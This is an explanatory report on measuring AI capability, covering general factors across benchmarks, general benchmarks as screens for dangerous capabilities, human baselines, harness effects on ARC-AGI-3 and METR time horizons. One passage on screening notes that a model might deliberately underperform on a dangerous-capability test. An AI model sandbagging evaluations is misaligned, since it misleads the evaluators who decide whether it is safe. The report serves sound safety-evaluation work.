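Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, holds that different tests need different specific skills, but most also need some of the same control processes, such as attention and holding information in mind. A person who can't keep track of the steps in a problem will do badly on many tests, however good their arithmetic or vocabulary is. In this theory, the general factor reflects shared bottlenecks rather than a single ability.

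The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a broader objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), accusing Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating a mathematical summary as if it were a thing in the head. He gave the example of quantities that had all risen over the same ten years, including his own age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor behind them, but that factor wouldn't correspond to anything.

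Defenders of g can answer that Gould's example depends on a shared trend over time, whereas the positive manifold still appears when people take several tests in the same week. They also point out that g barely depends on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites work in which independently designed sets of tests produced general factors that correlated above 0.95. This is good evidence that g isn't an accident of one test, but it doesn't rule out Thomson's explanation. If ten tests each use a random 47% of the skills, together they use 99.8% of them, so two large sets of tests would measure nearly the same total.

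Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the pattern. Thomson, van der Maas, and Kovacs and Conway all accept the pattern but deny that it has a single cause. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, suggested that the cause was something like the brain's speed or efficiency.

Which theory is right makes little difference for predicting how people will do on a new test, but it matters more for predicting the effects of deliberately training one ability. If g were a single cause and training raised it, every ability would improve. Under Thomson's theory, training would help only on tests that used the trained skills. AI developers routinely train particular abilities, so the cause of the general factor in AI models is a practical question.

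### The evidence from AI models

A general factor describes a population, not a single system. If every model's score on every test fell by half, the correlations between tests would stay the same, and so would the factor. In an earlier paper, Gignac and Szodorai proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the pattern of correlations rather than a human level of ability, as psychologists do with general intelligence in people. In that sense, a collection of very weak models could show strong general intelligence. A strong factor may therefore be evidence that one ability predicts another, but it is not evidence that AI has reached human level.

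Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates to leave 591 models, and compared their scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor, for which they chose the more cautious term "artificial general ability", accounted for 66% of the variance. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models averaged about 14 billion parameters and got only 18% of primary-school maths word problems right.

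The comparison with people makes the general factor in AI models look stronger than it is. Some of the AI tests had thousands of questions, and longer tests correlate better because luck affects the scores less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the twelve AI tests measured spatial ability, and people's scores on verbal tests alone correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. These adjustments narrow the gap between AI models and people but don't close it.

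Studies of newer models also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. The same model could appear more than once with different reasoning settings. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor.

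Zhu also tested how well the other benchmarks predicted a model's score on each of the four work benchmarks. The plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors helped only with the simpler statistical methods, although those methods also predicted best. One number evidently captures most of what these benchmarks measure.

The number of factors researchers find depends partly on their tests and their rules for counting factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components pass parallel analysis. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors with another that found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that aren't diverse enough. In *Benchmark Scores = General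 Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a wider mix of benchmarks, including computer use, games and video. The first component explained only about half the variance. A weaker second component separated models that were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

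An ability can also correlate weakly with the others even when the average correlation is high. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle test adapted from Raven's matrices, and the scores correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. But if it is close to zero, a general index would not help predict this ability.

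### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. The study covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, although fewer than half of the possible scores were available. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component changed as follows:

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
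|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is uncertain because the last period has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test. The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported, though it still compares only eight models with seven.

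Correlations also fall when the models in a sample become more alike in general ability, so specialisation isn't the only possible explanation. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.90 because 90% of the variance in each comes from the general factor. If later models differ only half as much in general ability, that part of the variance falls to a quarter, from 0.90 to 0.225, while the part specific to each test stays at 0.10. The correlation is then 0.225 / 0.325, or 0.69, even though no model has become more specialised. The average correlation in Krakauer's data fell from 0.90 to 0.73 between the second and third periods. Scores were also approaching the maximum on some benchmarks, which would have reduced the measured differences between models.

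Krakauer also removed the general factor from scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the calculation would produce negative correlations even without such a tradeoff. When five benchmarks load about equally on the first component, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero after that component is removed. A positive remainder on one benchmark therefore requires negative remainders elsewhere, and the average correlation has to be close to −1/4.

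*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) has better evidence of a trade-off, because it measures general capability with separate tests. One of its benchmarks requires spatial reasoning about videos and another requires comparing several images. Scores on the two were uncorrelated overall, but among models with equal general capability the correlation was −0.36. A general index would not show this difference between otherwise equal models.

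### Release date, model size and shared data

Gould's example applies to AI models much better than to people. Models come out over several years, and the later ones are better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone explains 47% of the variance on a test of school arithmetic and 72% on a test of graduate-level science. If the date were all the two tests had in common, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

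Time explains only part of the pattern. After Krakauer removed the trend from five benchmarks, the correlations between them were still all positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimated change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

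Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it tracks, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test. For a developer comparing two models released a month apart, the general factor will probably be less informative than the reported percentages suggest.

Model size is another possible cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. A dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and Kearns suspected that it measured model size. Controlling for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

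Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects abilities directly, and the dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. The results don't really support Kearns's view that including size caused the split, because a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores, to allow for guessing and for slower progress near the top of each test, produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So whether a single factor dominates can depend on how researchers scale the scores.

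Size also may not be a competing explanation to general ability. A larger model may do better on many tasks because its size increases its general ability, in which case controlling for size removes part of what researchers are trying to measure. The same is true of release date. Zhu notes that newer models are trained with better data and methods, so the trend over time includes real progress.

Shared training data are harder to rule out as an explanation. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer points out that this could make their scores rise together without any shared mechanism. Developers also work to improve on all the benchmarks they know their customers look at.

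Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In a deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes the model better at all of them. In a contingent world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents didn't make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

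The difference matters for safety. In a deep world, a developer could hardly create a model that excelled at designing pathogens without also raising its general scores, whereas in a contingent world, the developer could do it by paying for the right training data, and the general scores might barely move. Correlations between models built for the same commercial goals can't show which world applies to a model built for an unusual goal.

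### General benchmarks as a screen for dangerous capabilities

Some developers already use general performance to decide which models need closer examination. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or has materially improved. The check uses general benchmarks and the model's origin, size, and types of input and output. Google repeats the full assessment only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. It may apply the same check to models that aren't at the frontier.

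Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) relies more heavily on general benchmarks. Microsoft tests its most advanced models on general, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long documents, spatial understanding, autonomy and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, the company then assesses it in more depth for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator for now, but plans to move towards testing dangerous capabilities more directly.

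How well such a screen works depends on the dangerous capability's loading on the general factor. If scores are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, a model with a general score of G has an expected score of λ × G in a domain with a loading of λ. Actual scores vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − λ²).

Suppose a model has a general score of 1 and danger begins at a score of 2 in some domain. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, the general factor accounted for 75% of the variance, which corresponds to a typical loading of √0.75, or 0.87. At that loading, the model's expected score in the domain is 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The danger point is therefore (2 − 0.87) / 0.49, or about 2.3, standard deviations above the expected score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the model has about a 1% chance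 of exceeding it. At a loading of 0.6, the danger point is (2 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 1.75 standard deviations above the expected score, and the chance is about 4%.

Both chances look small, but a company that screens models also needs to know how many dangerous ones the screen would miss. For example, it might fully assess only models with a general score of at least 1, which is about one model in six.

| Loading of the dangerous domain | Chance that a model with a general score of 1 is dangerous | Share of dangerous models that the screen misses |
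|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 30% |
| 0 | 2% | 84% |

At a loading of 0.87, this is a good screen because it avoids five-sixths of the assessments and misses 3% of the dangerous models. At 0.6, it misses almost a third of them. Each miss would mean a late trigger. The risk also adds up across domains. If five dangerous domains each have a loading of 0.6 and are otherwise independent, a model with a general score of 1 has a nearly one-in-five chance of being dangerous in at least one.

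None of the five main factor studies (by Ilić and Gignac, Haznitrama and colleagues, Zhu, Kearns, and Krakauer) includes a test designed to measure a dangerous capability, so they can't show how strongly such capabilities load on the general factor. Knowledge of virology probably loads highly, because it resembles the science questions on ordinary benchmarks, but the ability to deceive an evaluator or guide someone through a laboratory procedure may not. A developer could estimate these loadings by giving a few dozen past models both general and dangerous-capability tests, which would be worth doing before relying on a general screen.

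Even a known loading would mislead if the model being screened differed from the models used to estimate it. The calculation assumes that deviations from the expected score are random, but a developer that trains a model specifically to find software flaws deliberately produces a large deviation. This is a particular problem when screening later versions of a model, which often have roughly the same general ability as their predecessor plus extra training on particular tasks. Google's check can partly address this because it also considers a model's origin and may include short tests of the dangerous capabilities.

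Microsoft's rule for models that have been trained further leaves a larger gap. The company screens such a model when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original, but training a general model on specialised biology material or attack code could use far less. The gap mainly concerns models that have never had a deeper assessment, because those that have get another if further training might affect a dangerous capability. A specialised system such as the DNA model Evo 2 may escape a general screen altogether because it can't answer the benchmark questions.

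A screen also needs a fixed scale, because a screen that measured general ability relative to current models would become less strict every year. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index that places old and new models on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the method, with the caveat that one number can't fully describe a model and that the ranking of two models may differ between domains.

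A narrower comparison should work better where developers have the data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes developers comparing a new model with one they have already evaluated, for instance to see whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. A biology score should be more closely related to biological danger than an average that includes history and arithmetic.

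General indices are still useful. A single benchmark may contain wrong answers, or questions that a model saw in training, and combining dozens of benchmarks reduces some of the resulting error. A fixed index can show that models have started to improve faster, so a company knows to test more often. It also takes few enough resources to run repeatedly during training, when a full assessment would be impractical.

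An index can also help evaluators notice that a dangerous-capability test has gone wrong. A model with a general score of 2 should score about 1.74 in a domain with a loading of 0.87. If it scores 0, it is 3.5 standard deviations below the expected score, which would almost never happen by chance. The model may be weak in that domain, perhaps because its developer removed the relevant training data. But it may also have refused to answer, lacked the tools it needed or deliberately underperformed. Evaluators should find out which of these happened before they conclude that the model is safe.

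## What human tests and human baselines measure in an AI system

A developer may report that its model passed an exam written for people, or that it outperformed people on a benchmark. Exam results are useful mainly for what they predict. Someone who passes a written virology exam has usually spent years in laboratories, so passing is also some evidence that they can handle a virus. It is weaker evidence for a model, which can pass without any laboratory experience. The benchmark comparison has a different weakness, because its result depends on which people took part and what the testers let them do.

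### Measurement invariance

Before psychologists use a test on a new population, they check for measurement invariance, the property that a test measures the same thing, in the same way, in two populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a standard model of a test score:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

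The intercept is the expected score at zero ability. The loading is how many points the score rises per unit of ability. (If score and ability are both standardised and there is only one factor, this is the same loading as in factor analysis.) The error covers everything else, such as lucky guesses. Strict invariance requires that test takers with equal ability have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever population they come from, so all three parts have to match across populations.

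Suppose, in people, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 0.8 on an ability scale from 0 to 100. The table applies the human formula to one person and two invented models, ignoring error.

| Test taker | Intercept | Loading | Score | Ability according to the human formula | Actual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 0.8 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
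| Model that saw many of the questions in training | 40 | 0.8 | 70 | 75 | 37.5 |
| Model that misreads the test's diagrams | 10 | 0.4 | 46 | 45 | 90 |

A threshold set at a score of 70 would trigger early for the first model and late for the second, even though the second is much more capable. A larger error would make any single score less informative but would not change the average.

A weaker property, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. An 8-point gap between two models would then mean the same difference in ability as an 8-point gap between two people. But if the intercepts differed, nobody could tell from the scores whether a model was more or less able than a person, so calling a model human-level requires more than metric invariance.

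An ability's loading on general intelligence can even have opposite signs in people and AI models. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out that quick processing is a sign of intelligence in people, whereas small AI models typically run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. The AGI score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues allots 10 of its 100 points to speed, so a developer could conceivably gain some of those points by making a model smaller and less able.

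### The evidence that human tests don't transfer

Sühr and colleagues demonstrate the problem by giving GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. The questionnaire includes a statement that psychologists use to measure open-mindedness, which describes the test taker as inventive and good at finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in their answers. In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25 and the share of variance was about 6%. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 other statements, which the researchers had to leave out of the analysis.

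This evidence is weaker than it looks because the human figures come from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures come from random variation between runs of one model. If GPT-4 had a single fixed personality and its answers varied only through noise, its loadings would be low for that reason alone. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. A personality questionnaire also has no right answers, so the result may not carry over to tests of ability. Giving the same ability questions to many models and many people, then comparing the loadings, would be more informative.

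Their argument about comparisons between models is more troubling for the general indices that some companies use to screen models. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can raise a model's average score by training it on law, but hardly anyone would say that this makes the model more intelligent in general. So the same score may mean different things even for two language models.

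Human tests can still be useful for safety. Invariance matters when a test is a proxy for something else, as a written exam is for laboratory skill. Evaluators who watch a model break into a realistic network don't need to know whether the exercise measures the same mental trait in a model as in a human hacker.

### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) reply to this scepticism in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, arguing that the errors of people and AI systems do correlate, provided that researchers have a good measure of difficulty. They cite experiments on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which models' success rates fell smoothly as the tasks got harder by human standards.

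*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 153 people on 960 questions about images. Some of the models read the question and the image together, as chatbots do. On average, those models tended to miss the same questions as people who had studied the image at their own pace, and the overlap was greater than their accuracy alone would predict. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly under the easiest conditions, only two were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models of this type. Individual models were less predictable, and a single model could miss as many as 353 questions. Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, many of which depended on small details in large images.

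Human difficulty is therefore a reasonable guide to what will be difficult for models, at least on these tasks. But correlated errors don't establish invariance, which requires that the same score reflect the same ability in a model and a person. If training had raised a model's chance of success by 20 percentage points on every question, the order of difficulty would stay the same, but the model's score would overstate its ability compared with a person's. A strong average correlation also allows exceptions, and safety evaluators need to find those where a model can do something its other results wouldn't suggest.

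### Which people set the baseline

The same model may score far above a human baseline set by paid online crowd workers, about level with one set by graduates, and well below one set by specialists. The right group for a safety threshold depends on the threat. OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns novices, who could benefit from a model that knows much less than a specialist, so waiting until the model matched specialists would trigger the threshold late. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns models that remove the need for a world-leading specialist, and a model that outscored every crowd worker might still be far below it.

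Researchers often recruit whoever is convenient for human baselines. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no estimates of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues audited the papers behind 101 benchmarks made up of questions about images. Fifty-two reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

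The people behind a human baseline can also differ between charts in the same paper. *VISTA* (2026), which tests software that helps models reason about visual games and puzzles, takes its human baselines from three benchmarks. One study had 486 members of the public, another had 106 crowd workers with two minutes per game, and the third had 16 people with university degrees.

Benchmark designers sometimes describe a group's achievement as if it were one person's. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, says that humans can solve 100% of them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this meant that two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks in the first version, together solved them all. For the second version, it meant that at least two people had solved each task, out of as many as ten who tried it. If exactly two out of ten people solved each task, humans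 would have solved 100% by this measure, while the average person solved 20%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the human baseline for the third version of the benchmark, which consists of unfamiliar games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed that level. If five of the ten completed a level, its baseline is the third-best performance out of ten, which is well above the typical player's.

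The score for a level is the baseline number of moves divided by the test taker's number of moves, squared, with a small allowance for beating the baseline. Someone who needs 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets (10/20)², or 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored about 48%. A model that scored 60% would therefore be well below the official human baseline but above the average human tester.

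The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a language model while overlooking the mistakes people make. ARC Prize reasonably reports that people can solve every task, since this shows that the tasks are possible. But readers would be wrong to take 100% as an ordinary person's score.

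### A benchmark on which the verdict flips

Kang and colleagues show that the verdict can change even when the people and the questions stay the same. Their participants saw some images for 80 milliseconds, about long enough to get the gist of a scene, and others for as long as they wanted. The question came either before or after the image.

People who glimpsed an image and then read the question about it were right 67% of the time, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When people read the question first and took their time, they were right 81% of the time, and only 6 models beat them. Whether the other seven models were above human level therefore depended on the viewing conditions, which benchmark reports almost never mention. On one of the ten benchmarks, these conditions changed human accuracy by 24 percentage points.

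Kang and colleagues recommend the slower condition as the standard because it best matches how models take these tests, but they don't regard it as the limit of what people can do. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but their participants reached 60.6% even under the best conditions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions and answer formats differed. Participants also viewed the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so they may have been unable to see the answer.

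Safety evaluators can at least report enough for readers to notice such differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human and AI tests or, if there is no human baseline, to explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

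### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to keep humans as the reference but replace convenient samples with everyone alive. They estimate the share p of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and define its difficulty as

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, each level is ten times rarer than the one below. The last column assumes a world population of 8 billion.

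| Share of people who succeed (p) | Difficulty (L) | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −log₁₀(0.1) = 1 | 800 million |
| 1% | −log₁₀(0.01) = 2 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | −log₁₀(0.001) = 3 | 8 million |

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use language models to extrapolate. They give the model a question, the success rate in some sample and a description of the people in it. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA, an international school assessment, solved a problem about walking speed. The model then estimates the success rate for the whole world, accounting for age, schooling, health and how much people forget after they leave school.

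To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the people of one country, and asked them to predict the known rate for the full sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with the known rates and an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.83 on PISA and only 0.53 to 0.71 on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The unadjusted subgroup rates had an average correlation of 0.83 on TIMSS, so the language models made the estimates worse.

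The TIMSS correlation also varied by country. It was about 0.59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, and close to zero in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as useful evidence of how cultural distance affects the method. It is also a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the world, because most of the world is culturally distant from the United States. Each subgroup was also part of the sample that the model had to predict, so some agreement was guaranteed. And no one can check the final step from a sample to all of humanity.

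The scale builds on ADeLe, a method for rating the demands that a question makes on different abilities. ADeLe assumed a base of about 10 for every ability, meaning that the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 10 with each level. Romero and colleagues found bases from about 1.26 for spatial reasoning to 32 for the volume of work. Over two levels, the share who succeed would therefore fall by a factor of about 1,000 for volume (32²) but only 1.6 for spatial reasoning (1.26²). Without recalibration, "level 3" in one ability is not comparable to "level 3" in another.

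The scale is attractive for safety work because it counts people who can do something. Suppose that an attack needs two skills, each at level 2. If the skills are independent, one person in 10,000 has both, which is 800,000 people worldwide. A model that reliably supplied one of the skills would raise that to 80 million. But if the same people tend to have both skills, the number could already be 80 million, and the model would add nothing. The skill levels are the same in both cases, so a threat model would also need data on how the skills overlap.

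Like the sample of adults that Google DeepMind plans to test, the method is of little use so far for the rarest skills. A procedure that 8,000 people can carry out has a difficulty of 6, but Romero and colleagues calibrated the scale on school and reasoning questions, which are a poor basis for extrapolating that far. Counting the relevant specialists directly would probably be better. The formula also gives no finite level to tasks that nobody can do. Its highest finite level is about 9.9, for a task that only one person on Earth can do.

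### How GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Test conditions can change a model's result as much as they can change a person's. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages the model's memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

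| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. That may be because a model that does all its thinking in visible replies loses none of it between moves.

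OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it became too long. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% under these conditions and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed the history.

ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the standard harness. It gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the human players could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions people were tested under. ARC Prize now reports both results.

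Many readers saw only Astra's 99.9% score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented it as saturating the benchmark. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a comparison of this score with Sol's 7.8% then spread widely, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

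Test conditions can also make a model look more capable than it is. In another ARC Prize trial, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and search programs, while the human players had no such tools. Designers can also build their own understanding of a game into a harness. With one specialised harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Training data can also raise scores. While solving an earlier ARC test, Gemini 3 used the test's own numbering of colours, which nobody had given it, so it had probably seen similar puzzles in training.

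For a fair comparison between Astra and people, researchers should match the tools and memory available to each. A safety evaluation should instead give the model whatever an attacker realistically could, because an attacker would not turn off its memory. If an evaluation of cyberattacks had used a harness like the standard one, it might have found a third of the capability that users had, and a threshold that relied on it would have triggered late.

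### Mistaking an obstacle for a lack of ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways in which researchers judge models unfairly by human standards. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability in question, when something else may have caused the failure. Psychologists routinely allow for this in people, since a nervous student can fail an exam on a subject they know well.

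The way a model is tested can hide an ability. To test grammar, researchers can ask a model which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can check directly which one it assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the direct method often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill that using grammar doesn't. Limits on computation can also hide an ability. A model may fail a mathematics problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out its reasoning.

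The people in a comparison may also have had more help than the models. In one study, people beat language models at handling complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

It can be hard to say which obstacles are auxiliary. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did much worse, which suggested that they couldn't really reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Webb and colleagues have a point, but so do Lewis and Mitchell, since reasoning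 that fails in an unfamiliar alphabet isn't very general.

A safety evaluator can leave that argument unsettled, because it matters more whether a user could remove the obstacle. Anyone can give a model a tool that counts, for example. But some obstacles remain in real use. If a model needs a hundred guesses to get into an account and the real system locks after five, a test with unlimited guesses overstates the danger.

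The other bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't work the way a person would. They argue that a model can add if its method also works on new sums, even if people don't add that way. A model that had only memorised a long list of sums would fail on new ones, so they don't count it as able to add.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 is reasonable for measuring intelligence but can be wrong for measuring danger. *ARC-AGI-3* deliberately penalises trial and error, and stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline number of moves. A model that finished every level just under that limit would score about 4%. If the task were breaking into a hospital's network and nobody noticed the extra attempts, this model would do the same damage as an efficient one.

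Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard, since it is the one undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. They accept that researchers have to start with human abilities as a template for what to look for, but deny that a model must match the template to count as competent. Evaluators can likewise use human tests to decide which abilities to look for in a model, but a failed test is poor evidence that the model is safe until they know why it failed.

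## Human working time as a measure of AI capability

An evaluator can measure a model by how much skilled human work it can do, rather than by an exam. METR does this with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. When it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the expert.

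### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It combined two collections of software and research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 shorter tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

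METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically about four people try each task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of 2 and 8 hours give a task length of 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

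The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the model's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) is its odds.
- t is the human time for the task.
- α is higher for more capable models.
- β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles.

An AI model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires an 80% chance of success.

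### Current figures and their error ranges

The estimates have risen quickly. Those for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the original set of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other two.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
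| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January update, calculates that they now grow about tenfold a year, or one doubling roughly every three and a half months. The earlier rate was equivalent to about 3.3-fold growth a year.

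The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. The model also passes so much of the suite that it is hard to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

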